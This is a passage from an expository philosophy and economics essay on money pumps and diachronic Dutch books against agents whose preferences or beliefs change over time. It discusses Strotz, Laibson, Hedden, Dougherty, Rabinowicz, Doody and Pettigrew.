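The two inequalities involve different functions, so they don't form a cycle. But both functions rank tacos with all his money above tacos with $2 less, so he has lost by both Monday's and Wednesday's standards.

A man who changes his mind once will make only two such trades. The exploiter can charge him a further fee only if he changes his mind again, whereas Alex, whose preferences ran in a circle, could have gone on for 33 rounds. But the exploiter doesn't have to predict the change. He only has to offer the right voucher on each day, and two traders who had never met could make the two trades between them. If the change surprises the exploiter as much as the man, the exploiter meets the equal-information condition and still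 makes $2.

New information can also lead someone to swap and swap back. Suppose the man buys the pizza voucher and then reads that the pizzeria's oven has broken. He also pays twice, but on Monday the loss was only possible. Information cannot make a reversal certain in advance, because if he were going to prefer tacos whatever he learned by Wednesday, he would already have had reason to prefer them on Monday. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* proves a related result for people who have one favourite option and like others less the further they are from it. When such people revise their choices after learning something, an observer can rule out stable preferences only if the later ranking of some pair of options always reverses the earlier one.

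The two-swap pump fails against an agent with foresight. If the man knows on Monday that he will want tacos on Wednesday, he will refuse to buy the pizza voucher, because he would end up with tacos either way and buying it would leave him $2 poorer.

He does need to be fairly sure, though. Let p be the probability he gives on Monday to changing his mind. If he buys the pizza voucher and doesn't change his mind, he gains $4 by Monday's standards, and if he does change it, he loses $2. His expected gain is

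4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p,

which is positive whenever p is below two thirds. A man who is in fact certain to change his mind, but who puts the chance at one half, will still lose his $2.

### Reversals that come with the calendar

An exploiter could wait a long time for someone to stop liking pizza, but some reversals are much more regular. The economist Robert Strotz explained why in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who decides how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each future date a weight. He distinguished weights that depend on the calendar date from weights that depend on how far away the date is. Someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday gives that day a weight that stays the same as it approaches. A weight that depends on how far away the date is changes every day.

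Strotz showed that a person who weights future dates by how far away they are generally won't stick to his best plan if he is free to reconsider it later, even if everything turns out as he expected. The exception is someone who discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. In 1956, the weights on 1957 and 1958 are 0.9 and 0.81, and in 1957 they are 1 and 0.9. The ratio is 10 to 9 both times, so in 1957 the person divides his consumption between the two years as he had planned. Strotz proved that only a constant rate has this property, because with any other pattern of weights that depend on distance, the ratio between some pair of dates changes as they get closer.

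Present bias is the simplest such pattern, and *Four days later in Cincinnati* gives the usual formula for it. A reward worth v now is worth

βδᵗv

if it comes after a delay of t. The factor δ is ordinary discounting at a constant rate. The factor β, which is less than 1, applies once to everything that is not immediate.

Take the person who prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50, and suppose that β is 0.4, δ is 1, and each apple is worth 1. Today the two apples are worth 0.8 to her and the single apple 0.4. On day 50, the single apple is worth 1 and the two apples, still a day away, are worth 0.8. If she starts with a promise of one apple on day 50, she will pay a cent today to exchange it for two apples on day 51. On day 50 she will pay another cent to change back. She ends up with the one apple she was originally promised and has lost two cents.

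In a related model, hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward rises along a smooth curve that steepens sharply as the reward gets close. The curve for a small early reward can then cross the curve for a larger later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological research suggesting that people and other animals discount this way. Ainslie argues in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that a competitor can exploit someone with such preferences by buying from her whenever her valuations sink too low and selling back to her when they rise.

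Impatience alone doesn't produce a sure loss. A person who always values a reward half as much for each day it is delayed will sell tomorrow's apples very cheaply, and a lender could profit from her. But her ranking of two dated rewards never reverses, so she will not pay to undo a trade she has paid to make.

Strotz described three ways people might respond to their own reversals. Some don't notice the problem and keep making plans and abandoning them. He called them spendthrifts, and they correspond to naive agents. Others notice and restrict their later choices in advance, which he called precommitment. If they can't do that, they can rule out every plan they know they would abandon and choose the best of the rest. He called this consistent planning, and it is what sophisticated agents do.

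### Three days of trading

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) shows in full how an exploiter can profit from present bias. A naive agent called Naif lives for three days and consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃ units on days 1, 2 and 3. The utility of each day's consumption is its natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Naif gives the current day's utility full weight and each later day's utility a weight of one half.

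| When Naif is choosing | What Naif maximises |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) |
| Day 2 | ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ |
| Day 3 | ln c₃ |

On day 1, Naif cares equally about days 2 and 3 and expects to go on doing so. But on day 2, Naif will care twice as much about day 2 as about day 3.

Naif starts with (3, 2, 1), meaning three units for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3. On day 1 an exploiter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The exploiter values units equally whatever their date, so he looks for the smallest total that Naif will accept in exchange for the original six. That bundle must be exactly as good for Naif as (3, 2, 1). (If Naif needs a reason to say yes, the exploiter can add a crumb.)

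An extra unit raises the logarithm of c by about 1/c. On day 1, then, an extra unit is worth 1/c₁ to Naif if it comes that day, 1/(2c₂) if it comes on day 2, and 1/(2c₃) if it comes on day 3. In the cheapest bundle these three values are equal, because otherwise the exploiter could save something by moving consumption to the day on which Naif valued it most. So c₁ = 2c₂ = 2c₃. Call the amount on each of the last two days x. Naif is indifferent when

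ln 2x + ½(ln x + ln x) = ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1).

The left side is ln(2x²) and the right side is ln(3√2), so x² = 3/√2 and x is about 1.46. The exploiter offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), Naif accepts, and the exploiter keeps 0.17 units.

Naif consumes 2.91 units and wakes up on day 2 holding 1.46 units for that day and 1.46 for the next. Since day 2 now counts double, the cheapest bundle has c₂ = 2c₃. If y is the amount on day 3, Naif is indifferent when

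ln 2y + ½ ln y = ln x + ½ ln x,

which gives y = x/2^(2/3), or about 0.92. The exploiter offers 1.84 units for day 2 and 0.92 for day 3, and Naif accepts again.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total | Exploiter's gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 | 0.17 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 | 0.33 |

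Naif ends up with less on each of the three days. The exploiter has taken a third of a unit, between 5% and 6% of what Naif owned.

The trades are a smoother version of the swap and swap back. On day 1, Naif gives up 0.09 units of day 1's consumption and 0.54 units of day 2's to get 0.46 more on day 3. On day 2, Naif gives up 0.54 units of day 3's consumption to get only 0.38 more on day 2. Laibson lets a different exploiter make each offer, so neither needs to plan beyond a single trade. But each must be a monopolist, because if sellers competed, the same consumer would finish with (3, 2, 1).

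A sophisticated agent with the same preferences and the same six units loses nothing. She knows that whatever she holds on the morning of day 2, that day's exploiter will trade with her until she has twice as much for day 2 as for day 3. So anything she agrees to on day 1 will end in a bundle of the form (c₁, 2c, c), and she judges the first offer by that final bundle. She accepts only if

ln c₁ + ½(ln 2c + ln c) ≥ ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1),

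which simplifies to c₁ × c ≥ 3. The exploiters want to make her total, c₁ + 3c, as small as possible. But c₁ and 3c are two numbers whose product is at least 9, and two positive numbers with a product of at least 9 always add up to at least 6. The only way to reach 6 is c₁ = 3 and c = 1, which is the bundle she already has. If she turns down every offer on day 1, she reaches day 2 with two units for that day and one for the next. That is already the ratio she will want, so the second exploiter has nothing profitable to offer her either.

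On day 1 she would prefer to move some consumption from day 2 to day 3, as Naif did, but she knows she would later move it back.

### A loss that the agent sees coming

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist and knows that he will become a conservative. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) adapts the story into a case in which foreseeing the change does not protect the nobleman from a sure loss. The nobleman is 20 and will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60, whether or not he signed, he will be able to give $50,000, the legal maximum, to right-wing causes. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel out.

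His choices form a tree that forks when he is 20. Each branch forks again when he is 60, so there are four paths.

| At 20 | At 60 | Result | Ranking at 20 | Ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Gives | $50,000 to each side, nothing kept | 3rd | 3rd |
| Signs | Doesn't give | $50,000 to the left, $50,000 kept | 1st | 4th |
| Doesn't sign | Gives | $50,000 to the right, $50,000 kept | 4th | 1st |
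| Doesn't sign | Doesn't give | $100,000 kept | 2nd | 2nd |

Backward induction starts with the older man. If he signed at 20, he gives to the right because he would rather cancel the gift to the left than let it stand. If he didn't sign, he gives to the right because that is his favourite outcome. The young man can foresee that he will give to the right either way, so he is choosing between two donations that cancel out and a single donation to the right. He prefers the former, so he signs, and 40 years later he gives away the rest. Both the young man and the old man would have preferred to keep the $100,000, all of which could go to a single printer who produced the leaflets for both campaigns.

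Hedden points out that the younger and older man are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed than if both did. Here, donating takes the place of confessing. Prisoners who can make a binding agreement will both stay silent. But the nobleman at 20 cannot get anything from himself at 60 in return for not donating, because the older man chooses 40 years later, when nothing he does can affect the younger man's decision.

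The man with the dinner vouchers avoided a loss by looking ahead because his second trade depended on his first. If he kept his taco voucher on Monday, he would have no reason to trade on Wednesday. The nobleman, however, will be able to give to the right no matter what he does at 20, and refusing to sign would only leave nothing to counter that gift.

Tom Dougherty used the same device to improve the pump against circular preferences, in a version that Hedden recounts. The agent prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, and starts with one of each. For 10 cents a time, it can swap cherry for blueberry, blueberry for apple, and apple for cherry. Because it already owns all three pies, it can make each swap whether or not it makes the others. If it follows its preferences, it ends with the same three pies and 30 cents less.

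The nobleman's story works only if he expects what Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call a fundamental preference change. If he expected to become a conservative by discovering good arguments for conservatism, he should already be a less confident socialist. For Hedden's case to work, the nobleman must expect to acquire aims that he now rejects.

### Two pills and an extra minute of pain

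Political conversions are fairly rare, but nearly everyone tends to prefer a painful experience to be over, even if that means it was longer. Parfit asked his readers to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either they had a long operation yesterday, or they will have a shorter one tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the long one. Yet before either operation, they would have preferred the short one.

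Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, found that this reversal can affect a person's choices if they are also averse to risk, even though nobody can choose whether an operation has already happened. Being averse to risk here means always being willing to accept some small increase in average pain in return for a smaller gap between the better and the worse outcome.

A patient enters hospital on Monday, and a fair coin toss determines which of two courses of treatment he will have. The early course is four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. The late course is three hours on Thursday. Drugs prevent him from remembering any surgery, so on Wednesday he will not know which course he is on, though he will know the date. The hospital offers him two pills, and he knows about both from the start.

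- Help Early is available on Monday. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if he is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if he is on the late course.
- Help Late is available on Wednesday. It lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if he is on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes if he is on the late course.

On Monday all the pain is still to come, so the early course, with five hours of pain, is worse than the late course, with three. Help Early reduces the pain in the early course and increases it in the late course. This narrows the gap between them by an hour and adds only one minute to his average pain, which Dougherty assumes he will accept.

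On Wednesday the patient cares much less about any pain on Tuesday, because it is over. The early course now means a short operation to come and the late course a long one, so the late course has become the worse outcome. The Help Late pill improves the late course and narrows the gap between the two by an hour without changing his average future pain, so he takes that pill too.

| Pills taken | Thursday's pain, early course | Thursday's pain, late course | Gap in future pain on Monday | Gap in future pain on Wednesday |
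|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 h | 3 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Help Early only | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h | 3 h |
| Help Late only | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 1 h |
| Both | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h | 2 h |

Taking both pills leaves the patient with the risk he started with and one more minute of pain, whichever way the coin fell. Dougherty calls him a pain pump. The choice of one minute was arbitrary, and the loss can be as small as the least extra pain he would accept to reduce his risk.

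Knowing about the second pill in advance doesn't help him. If he is going to refuse Help Late, taking Help Early on Monday narrows the gap from two hours to one. If he is going to take Help Late, taking Help Early narrows it from three hours to two. Taking Help Late on Wednesday also narrows the gap, whatever he did on Monday. He therefore prefers to take each pill when it is offered, but on both days he would rather refuse both pills than take both. His preferences have the same structure as the nobleman's. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?*, a later reply to Dougherty, accepts that people with this combination of attitudes face a guaranteed increase in pain.

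Preferring pain to be past can influence choices without any aversion to risk, though the result need not be a sure loss. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) describes Victoria, who cares as much about one hour of future pain as about five hours of past pain. On Saturday she decides that her fair share of cleaning a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. After working those hours on Sunday, she reflects that they now count for no more than one future hour, so by her own measure she has hardly begun. If she goes back to work, she suffers more than she planned to, but the river ends up cleaner.

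### Binding one's later choices

The patient and the nobleman could both avoid a sure loss if they could settle their later choices in advance. Hedden calls this self-binding, which means doing something now that makes one's later self act in a particular way. An agent that foresees all the offers and can bind itself at no cost will never suffer a sure loss, because it can choose the plan of refusing every offer, just as an agent with a fixed utility function can.

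Binding himself in advance protects an agent's earlier self better than his later one. Rather than keep the $100,000, a nobleman who could bind himself would sign the contract and prevent himself from giving to the right, which is his favourite outcome at 20 and his least favourite at 60. If the patient could bind himself on Monday, he would take Help Early and make sure that he refused Help Late, leaving him on Wednesday with a three-hour gap, the largest of the four possibilities. In both cases one self gets what he wanted, so the agent has not lost for nothing, but the other self would have preferred even the two donations or the two pills.

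Naive agents do not benefit from being able to bind themselves. On day 1, Naif expects to leave the new bundle alone on day 2, so would see no point in locking it up.

Arrangements that let people bind their future choices are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who signs up for automatic pension contributions, in a scheme that penalizes early withdrawal and requires a month's notice to leave. Laibson also mentions assets that are hard to sell, such as a house. Ainslie reports that pigeons and rats can learn to use a device whose only effect is to stop them from changing their preference later, though he thinks such direct methods are of limited use in everyday life. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure what they would want and what opportunities they would have. Because they aren't sure, they will also pay to keep their options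 open.

Binding oneself often costs money. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail prices, although buying a larger stock to keep at home would have been cheaper.

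An exploiter can turn this into a pump that works only on agents with foresight. Suppose the man with the changing tastes starts the week with a pizza voucher. On Monday the exploiter tells him that on Wednesday he will offer a free swap for a taco voucher, unless the man pays him $1 now. The man knows he would accept the swap on Wednesday, and on Monday he prefers pizza with $1 less to tacos, so he pays. He eats pizza on Friday, but he could have done so without losing the dollar by refusing both offers. A naive man would expect to refuse the swap, so he would keep his dollar on Monday and then take the tacos on Wednesday. He would lose the pizza he wanted on Monday, but no money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump against circular preferences works in the same way.

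Laibson's sophisticated agent was safe from this only because of what she started with. Suppose she had (3, 1.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 2, 1). On day 2 an exploiter could trade her down to 1.89 units for day 2 and 0.94 for day 3, making a profit of 0.17 units. On day 1 she would give up as much as 0.33 units of that day's consumption to prevent this trade. If the exploiter took the full amount and stayed away, he would earn about twice as much as by trading, and she would finish with (2.67, 1.5, 1.5), which is less than she started with on day 1 and no more on the other days.

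The table shows where a sure loss is possible, assuming that the agent's preferences will in fact change.

| | The agent cannot bind itself | It can bind itself for free | It can bind itself only by paying the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not foresee the change | Yes: the two swaps, Laibson's three days | Yes, because it sees no reason to bind itself | Yes, for the same reason |
| It foresees the change | Yes, if the later offer comes whatever it does first: the nobleman, the two pills | No | Yes: it may pay to keep what it already has |

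If the agent foresees the change in its preferences but cannot bind its later choices, the order of the offers matters a great deal. The agent can avoid a pump whose second trade reverses the first by declining the first. To make the agent lose, the exploiter needs a second offer that the agent will accept whether or not it took the first, and a first offer that still looks worth taking even though the agent expects to accept the second.

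## Whether a loss over time shows that the agent is irrational

The man with the dinner vouchers, the nobleman and the patient with the two pills all lose something for certain, but it doesn't follow that any of them is irrational. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a similar question for people whose beliefs change, and much of what they have said applies to preferences too.

### Betting against one's own future opinion

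In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to trust the opinions they will hold later. If P stands for a person's probabilities today and P′ for her probabilities at some later date, then for any claim H and any number k,

P(H, given that P′(H) = k) = k.

If she supposes that tomorrow she will think rain 50% likely, then on that supposition she should think it 50% likely now. Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book against anyone who violates it. The following story about rain adapts an example from Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, which is based on one by the philosopher David Christensen.

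A woman is planning a picnic for Saturday. On Thursday, she thinks there is a 20% chance that by Friday wishful thinking will lead her to put the chance of rain at 50%. She also thinks on Thursday that, if this happens, the chance of rain is 75%. A bookmaker offers her three deals.

- On Thursday she can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if her Friday estimate is one half.
- Also on Thursday, she can pay $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if it rains. She gets her money back if her Friday estimate is not one half.
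- On Friday, if her estimate is one half, the bookmaker offers her $10 for the rain ticket.

She considers each deal fair when she hears it, because a fifth of $5 is $1, three quarters of $20 is $15, and half of $20 is $10. But if she accepts them all, she loses a dollar whatever happens.

| | Ticket on her estimate | Rain ticket, bought Thursday | Rain ticket, sold Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
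| Estimate is one half, rain | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| Estimate is one half, no rain | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Estimate is not one half | −$1 | Refund | No offer | −$1 |

She could avoid the loss by refusing Thursday's tickets, if that also cancelled Friday's offer. Brian Skyrms ruled this out by having the bookmaker offer to buy a $20 rain ticket from her whenever her Friday estimate is one half, whatever she did on Thursday. If she has no ticket, she can still accept, but she must pay him the $20 herself if it rains. The bookmaker also pays her an extra 10 cents for every deal she accepts. She can foresee that she will accept Friday's offer if he makes it, and nothing she does on Thursday will change that. Buying Thursday's two tickets therefore improves her prospects by 20 cents. So she accepts every deal and ends up 70 or 80 cents poorer, depending on whether the Friday sale takes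 place.

In Rabinowicz's pump against circular preferences, the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. One trade leaves it with C, two with B, and three with A again, less a fee for each trade. It will accept the last offer whatever it holds, because every swap brings something it prefers. It will accept the second offer too, since refusing would leave it one step further back in the circle. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to three trades, while refusing it leads to two. The agent prefers A less three fees to B less two, so it accepts. Alex could stop after one purchase only because a refusal ended the dealing. The same reasoning works for a circle of any length and any number of offers, and the exploiter has good reason to persist because he earns a fee on every swap.

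The picnic bets are a poor defence of Reflection because the woman is right to distrust her Friday opinion. If she obeyed Reflection, she would be treating wishful thinking as expert advice. Rabinowicz makes the same point with someone who expects to be brainwashed. If such people may reasonably violate Reflection, and violating it exposes them to a sure loss, then exposure to a sure loss does not prove irrationality. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresees that the sirens will disturb his judgement. He replied with an argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

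Other philosophers have tried to reject the Dutch book argument for Reflection while keeping other Dutch book arguments. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The arguments for the ordinary laws of probability pass this test, but the argument for Reflection does not. The picnic bets suggest why, because the bookmaker's profit depends on one ticket being about the woman's own Friday estimate. If that ticket were about the weather in Rome, it could win without her selling the rain ticket cheaply.

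*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the case against people who violate Reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, they face no sure loss as long as they obey conditionalization, the rule that when people learn something, they should adopt the probabilities they previously held on the supposition that it was true. People who follow any other rule for changing their beliefs still face a sure loss. If that is right, the woman faces a sure loss because of her wishful thinking on Friday, not because she distrusts it on Thursday.

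### Two people with one bank account

Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker can make the same profit from two people. Suppose a wife thinks there is a one in five chance that her husband puts the chance of rain at one half, and that if he does, the real chance is three quarters. The bookmaker sells her the two Thursday tickets. If her husband does put the chance of rain at one half, the bookmaker buys the rain ticket from him for $10. The couple's shared bank account loses a dollar whether or not it rains. Neither of them need be irrational, since they disagree about rain and each bets alone. If so, it is hard to see why one woman must be irrational when her Thursday and Friday opinions disagree in the same way.

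Rabinowicz extends the objection to tastes. Suppose the couple own a landscape painting. The wife likes portraits best, then landscapes, then still lifes. The husband prefers still lifes to portraits. A dealer charges the wife $10 to swap the landscape for a portrait, charges the husband $10 to swap the portrait for a still life, and charges the wife another $10 to swap the still life for the landscape. The couple end up with their original painting and $30 less, although neither has circular preferences. Each swap makes sense to the person who agrees to it, even if both know what the dealer is doing.

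This comparison does little to excuse an agent whose preferences are circular at a single moment. Rabinowicz acknowledges that the picnic planner expects her judgement to get worse, while an agent with circular preferences expects to keep the same preferences throughout. A dealer could pump such an agent without involving a spouse. But the comparison fits changing preferences well, because the man with the vouchers has one orderly ranking on Monday and another on Wednesday, just as the wife and husband each have their own.

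In one respect the objection is even stronger for tastes than for beliefs. A person who wanted pizza on Monday and wants tacos on Wednesday need not have been mistaken on either day, whereas the woman's Friday estimate is a mistake. When two people disagree about rain, one of them will turn out to be closer to the truth, and each has some reason to ask what the other knows.

Unlike a couple, who can open separate accounts, a person cannot stop sharing money with their later self. People also usually have more influence over their own later choices than over their spouse's. These differences give a person more reason to prevent the loss and better means of doing so. Whether they also make the loss irrational depends on whether rationality requires people to use, or even to have, that influence.

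### Judging decisions one at a time

Hedden looked for an argument behind the common intuition that these losses are irrational. The one he found, which he calls the No Way Out argument, has two premises:

1. Preferences are irrational if, in some situation, an agent that has them will do something it rationally ought not to do, whatever it chooses.
2. Preferences that lead step by step to a foreseeable sure loss put the agent in such a situation.

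It follows that such preferences are irrational. The patient with the two pills shows how the second premise is meant to work. He prefers to take each pill when it is offered, so he ought to take it. But he would rather take neither pill than both, so he ought not to take both, and he cannot meet all three demands.

Hedden rejects the second premise because it applies "ought" to a sequence of actions. He holds that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions that person can make at that moment. His argument starts from a hiker who comes to a creek swollen with melted snow. She is able to wade across, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, so an option must be something she believes she can do. It must also be something she really can do, because nobody ought to do the impossible.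 Finally, two hikers with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, even if only one of them is strong enough to get across. Otherwise rationality could require one to wade in and the other to turn round, when both have the same reasons. Deciding to try to wade across meets these conditions, while actually wading across does not.

On this view, whether the patient is irrational depends on what he believes about his self-control. If he believes on Monday that he will carry out whatever he decides, he should decide to take Help Early and refuse Help Late, and it is irrational to take Help Early without deciding what to do on Wednesday. If he makes the right decision but reconsiders on Wednesday and takes Help Late, he was wrong about his self-control, but each decision was rational when he made it. If he thinks on Monday that he has no control over what he will do on Wednesday,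 taking Help Early is also rational. In the last two cases, he suffers an extra minute of pain without having made an irrational decision.

Someone might object that people do assess long stretches of conduct, as when they call a whole career foolish. Hedden reasonably answers that most ordinary actions are themselves sequences. Buying groceries, for example, consists of leaving the house, walking to the shop and putting fruit in a basket. If we assess decisions instead of actions, we don't have to say how finely to divide actions.

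Isaac Levi had reached a similar conclusion in 2002. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* reports and disputes it. Levi accepted that a Dutch book shows irrationality when all the bets come at once. Suppose a woman thinks each of two horses has a one-half chance of winning a race, but that the chance of either winning is only three quarters. She will pay $2 for a $4 ticket on each horse and sell for $3 a ticket that pays $4 if either wins. She loses a dollar whatever happens, so she has chosen something worse than refusing all three bets, which she could have done.

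Levi argued that when the offers come one after another, the agent never has the option of refusing them all. At the first offer, it can only accept or refuse that offer and predict what it will do about the rest. So it never picks an option worse than another one open to it. Levi compared its losses to a tax on having certain preferences, and being liable to a tax is not irrational.

Rabinowicz replies with an agent that could settle its answers to all the offers in advance, but deals with each one as it arrives. Like the woman at the races, that agent can refuse everything. He concludes that bets at one time and bets over time should be judged alike, and that neither kind proves irrationality by itself. In both, the exploiter profits because the agent makes its decisions separately. The arguments show which beliefs and preferences an agent needs to keep deciding that way safely. This seems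 a good answer to Levi's contrast between the two kinds of argument, but it does not refute his verdict on agents that cannot settle their later choices in advance.

Some exploitable preferences may still be irrational for other reasons. Hedden suggests a separate argument against circular preferences. A preference for A over B has support only if there is more reason to want A than B. Since "more reason than" cannot run in a circle, at least one preference in the circle must lack support. This argument doesn't depend on trades or losses, and it doesn't count against someone who has one orderly ranking on Monday and another on Wednesday.

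### Why swapping back looks foolish

If each decision can be rational, it is puzzling that the whole sequence so often looks silly. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem …*, begins with someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He takes no side on whether any rules of rationality apply across time, but tries to explain why there would seem to be such rules even if there were none.

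He compares two game shows. In the first, one box contains a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday, and the contestant knows which is which. She slightly prefers the beach, so she adds a $50 voucher to the beach box. Moments later she changes her mind and takes the skiing box, giving up the voucher. In the second show, the prizes are a ranch holiday and a cruise, and a die roll has determined which box each is in. The contestant prefers the ranch and knows it has a five-sixths chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch holiday turns out to be in box A, so she takes that box without the voucher.

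Both contestants gave up $50 they could have had along with the holiday they chose, but most people would probably call only the first one foolish. The second contestant's bet on her own tastes was reasonable, since adding the voucher to the beach box made sense as long as she thought there was at least an even chance that she would keep preferring the beach.

According to Doody, the difference is that only the first contestant could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken the beach box, everyone would have assumed that things had gone as she wanted. The second contestant's audience knew the odds and saw where she put the voucher. People depend on cooperation and look for partners who are predictable and don't keep losing bets. Doody thinks that people have therefore come to want a flattering and believable story about themselves for its own sake, much as they like sweet things even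 when the sweetener has no calories. If the first contestant wants such a story badly enough, taking the skiing box is a mistake by her own standards at that moment.

The evolutionary part of this explanation is speculative, as Doody says, although he cites psychological evidence that people care about how they present themselves even in private. The explanation does fit the cases in this debate. Doody points out that predictable changes, such as those that come with age, need not make a person hard to cooperate with. This may be why the nobleman seems unfortunate while the man who changes his mind about dinner within two days seems fickle. But on this explanation, the man has only a limited reason to refuse to swap back. He would have to eat a pizza he no longer wants to look consistent, and if he doesn't care much about looking consistent, paying to swap back is sensible.

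### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent would avoid these losses. The picnic planner could buy both of Thursday's tickets and refuse to sell on Friday. This plan earns her 20 cents on average by her Thursday estimates. McClennen held that adopting a plan changes how an agent later evaluates its options, so the picnic planner would no longer think selling worthwhile on Friday.

Rabinowicz agrees that the ability to stick to a plan is useful. People have it to different degrees, can improve it with practice, and find it easier to use over short periods than long ones. But he denies that rationality requires it. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it, and someone who can't control their later choices should take that into account now. He proposes that agents choose the best of the plans they expect to carry out. Resolute people will have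 more plans to choose from, but less resolute people can still choose rationally.

Gustafsson objected that a resolute agent refuses a trade it prefers, all things considered, only because of an earlier decision. An agent with circular preferences can reply that its plan serves preferences it still has, but an agent whose preferences have changed cannot. If the man plans on Monday to buy the pizza voucher and keep it, then on Wednesday he has to eat a dinner he doesn't want for the sake of an earlier self who, in the relevant sense, no longer exists and who ignored what he would want now. He would have a better reason to stick to a plan to refuse both swaps, because refusing both is better than accepting both by his preferences on both days. But a resolute man who considered only his Monday preferences would not choose that plan.

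Some philosophers see the ability to stick to plans as part of being a rational agent. Hedden mentions Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard, who stress the importance of forming intentions that guide later action. Their work could support the view that an agent that suffers a sure loss is irrational because it lacks the ability to bind itself, not because of its preferences. Rabinowicz accepts that anyone who makes plans needs some unity over time, but thinks a modest amount is enough. Buying a train ticket for next week requires some unity, but much less than promising to keep the politics of one's youth.

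### Giving weight to past and future selves

An agent could also try to avoid the conflict by considering the values of all its selves before choosing. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people decide using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. She already values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects that police training would make her value it even more. Averaging would let her count both her current values and the ones she expects to have.

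Whether this prevents a sure loss depends on the weights. Suppose a woman has an even chance of getting a ticket to *Hamilton* or to *In the Heights* this evening. In the morning *Hamilton* is worth $20 more to her, and in the afternoon *In the Heights* is worth $20 more. In the morning, an exploiter offers to raise her chance of getting *Hamilton* by ten percentage points for 50 cents. In the afternoon, whether or not she accepted, he offers to lower it by ten points for 50 cents. If she accepts both offers, she has even odds again and is a dollar poorer.

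Ten points are worth $2 to a woman who considers only her current preference. If she gives her current self a weight w and her other self the rest, they are worth

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2 dollars.

| Weights | Ten points towards *Hamilton*, morning | Ten points towards *In the Heights*, afternoon | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self only | $2.00 | $2.00 | Pays twice |
| 70% to the current self | $0.80 | $0.80 | Pays twice |
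| Half to each self | $0 | $0 | Never pays |
| 70% to the morning self all day | $0.80 | −$0.80 | Pays once, for better odds of *Hamilton* |

If the agent gives some weight to her other self's preferences, the exploiter can't charge her as much, but as Pettigrew recognises, he can still profit as long as she favours whichever self is current. When a different self becomes current, the weights shift, and so her averaged preferences change too. She is sure to avoid the loss only if the weights stay fixed.

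He thinks the only principled way to set the weights is to make them all equal, and he finds the result unattractive. A person would have to care as much about the values of a barely recognisable self fifty years away as about the values she has now. Equal weights can also favour adapting to bad circumstances. Suppose a person has a past, a present and a future self. If she works to reform an oppressive society, all three rate the result at 4. If she does nothing and learns to approve of the oppression, her past and present selves rate the result at 2 and her future self rates it at 9. The average is 4 for reform and about 4.3 for learning to approve, so under equal weights she should learn to approve.

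Pettigrew would therefore rather accept the possibility of a loss. He is replying partly to Arif Ahmed, who argued that giving less weight to more distant selves is irrational because it can make a person exploitable. Pettigrew answers that any change of preference can make a person exploitable, so by Ahmed's reasoning every change of preference would be irrational. He also points out that no other preferences would serve the theatregoer better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have paid only in the afternoon, and her 50 cents would have bought her better odds of seeing it. But if a friend had offered her a free choice of tickets in the morning and no chance to switch, she would have chosen *In the Heights*, which was the worse show by her actual morning preference.

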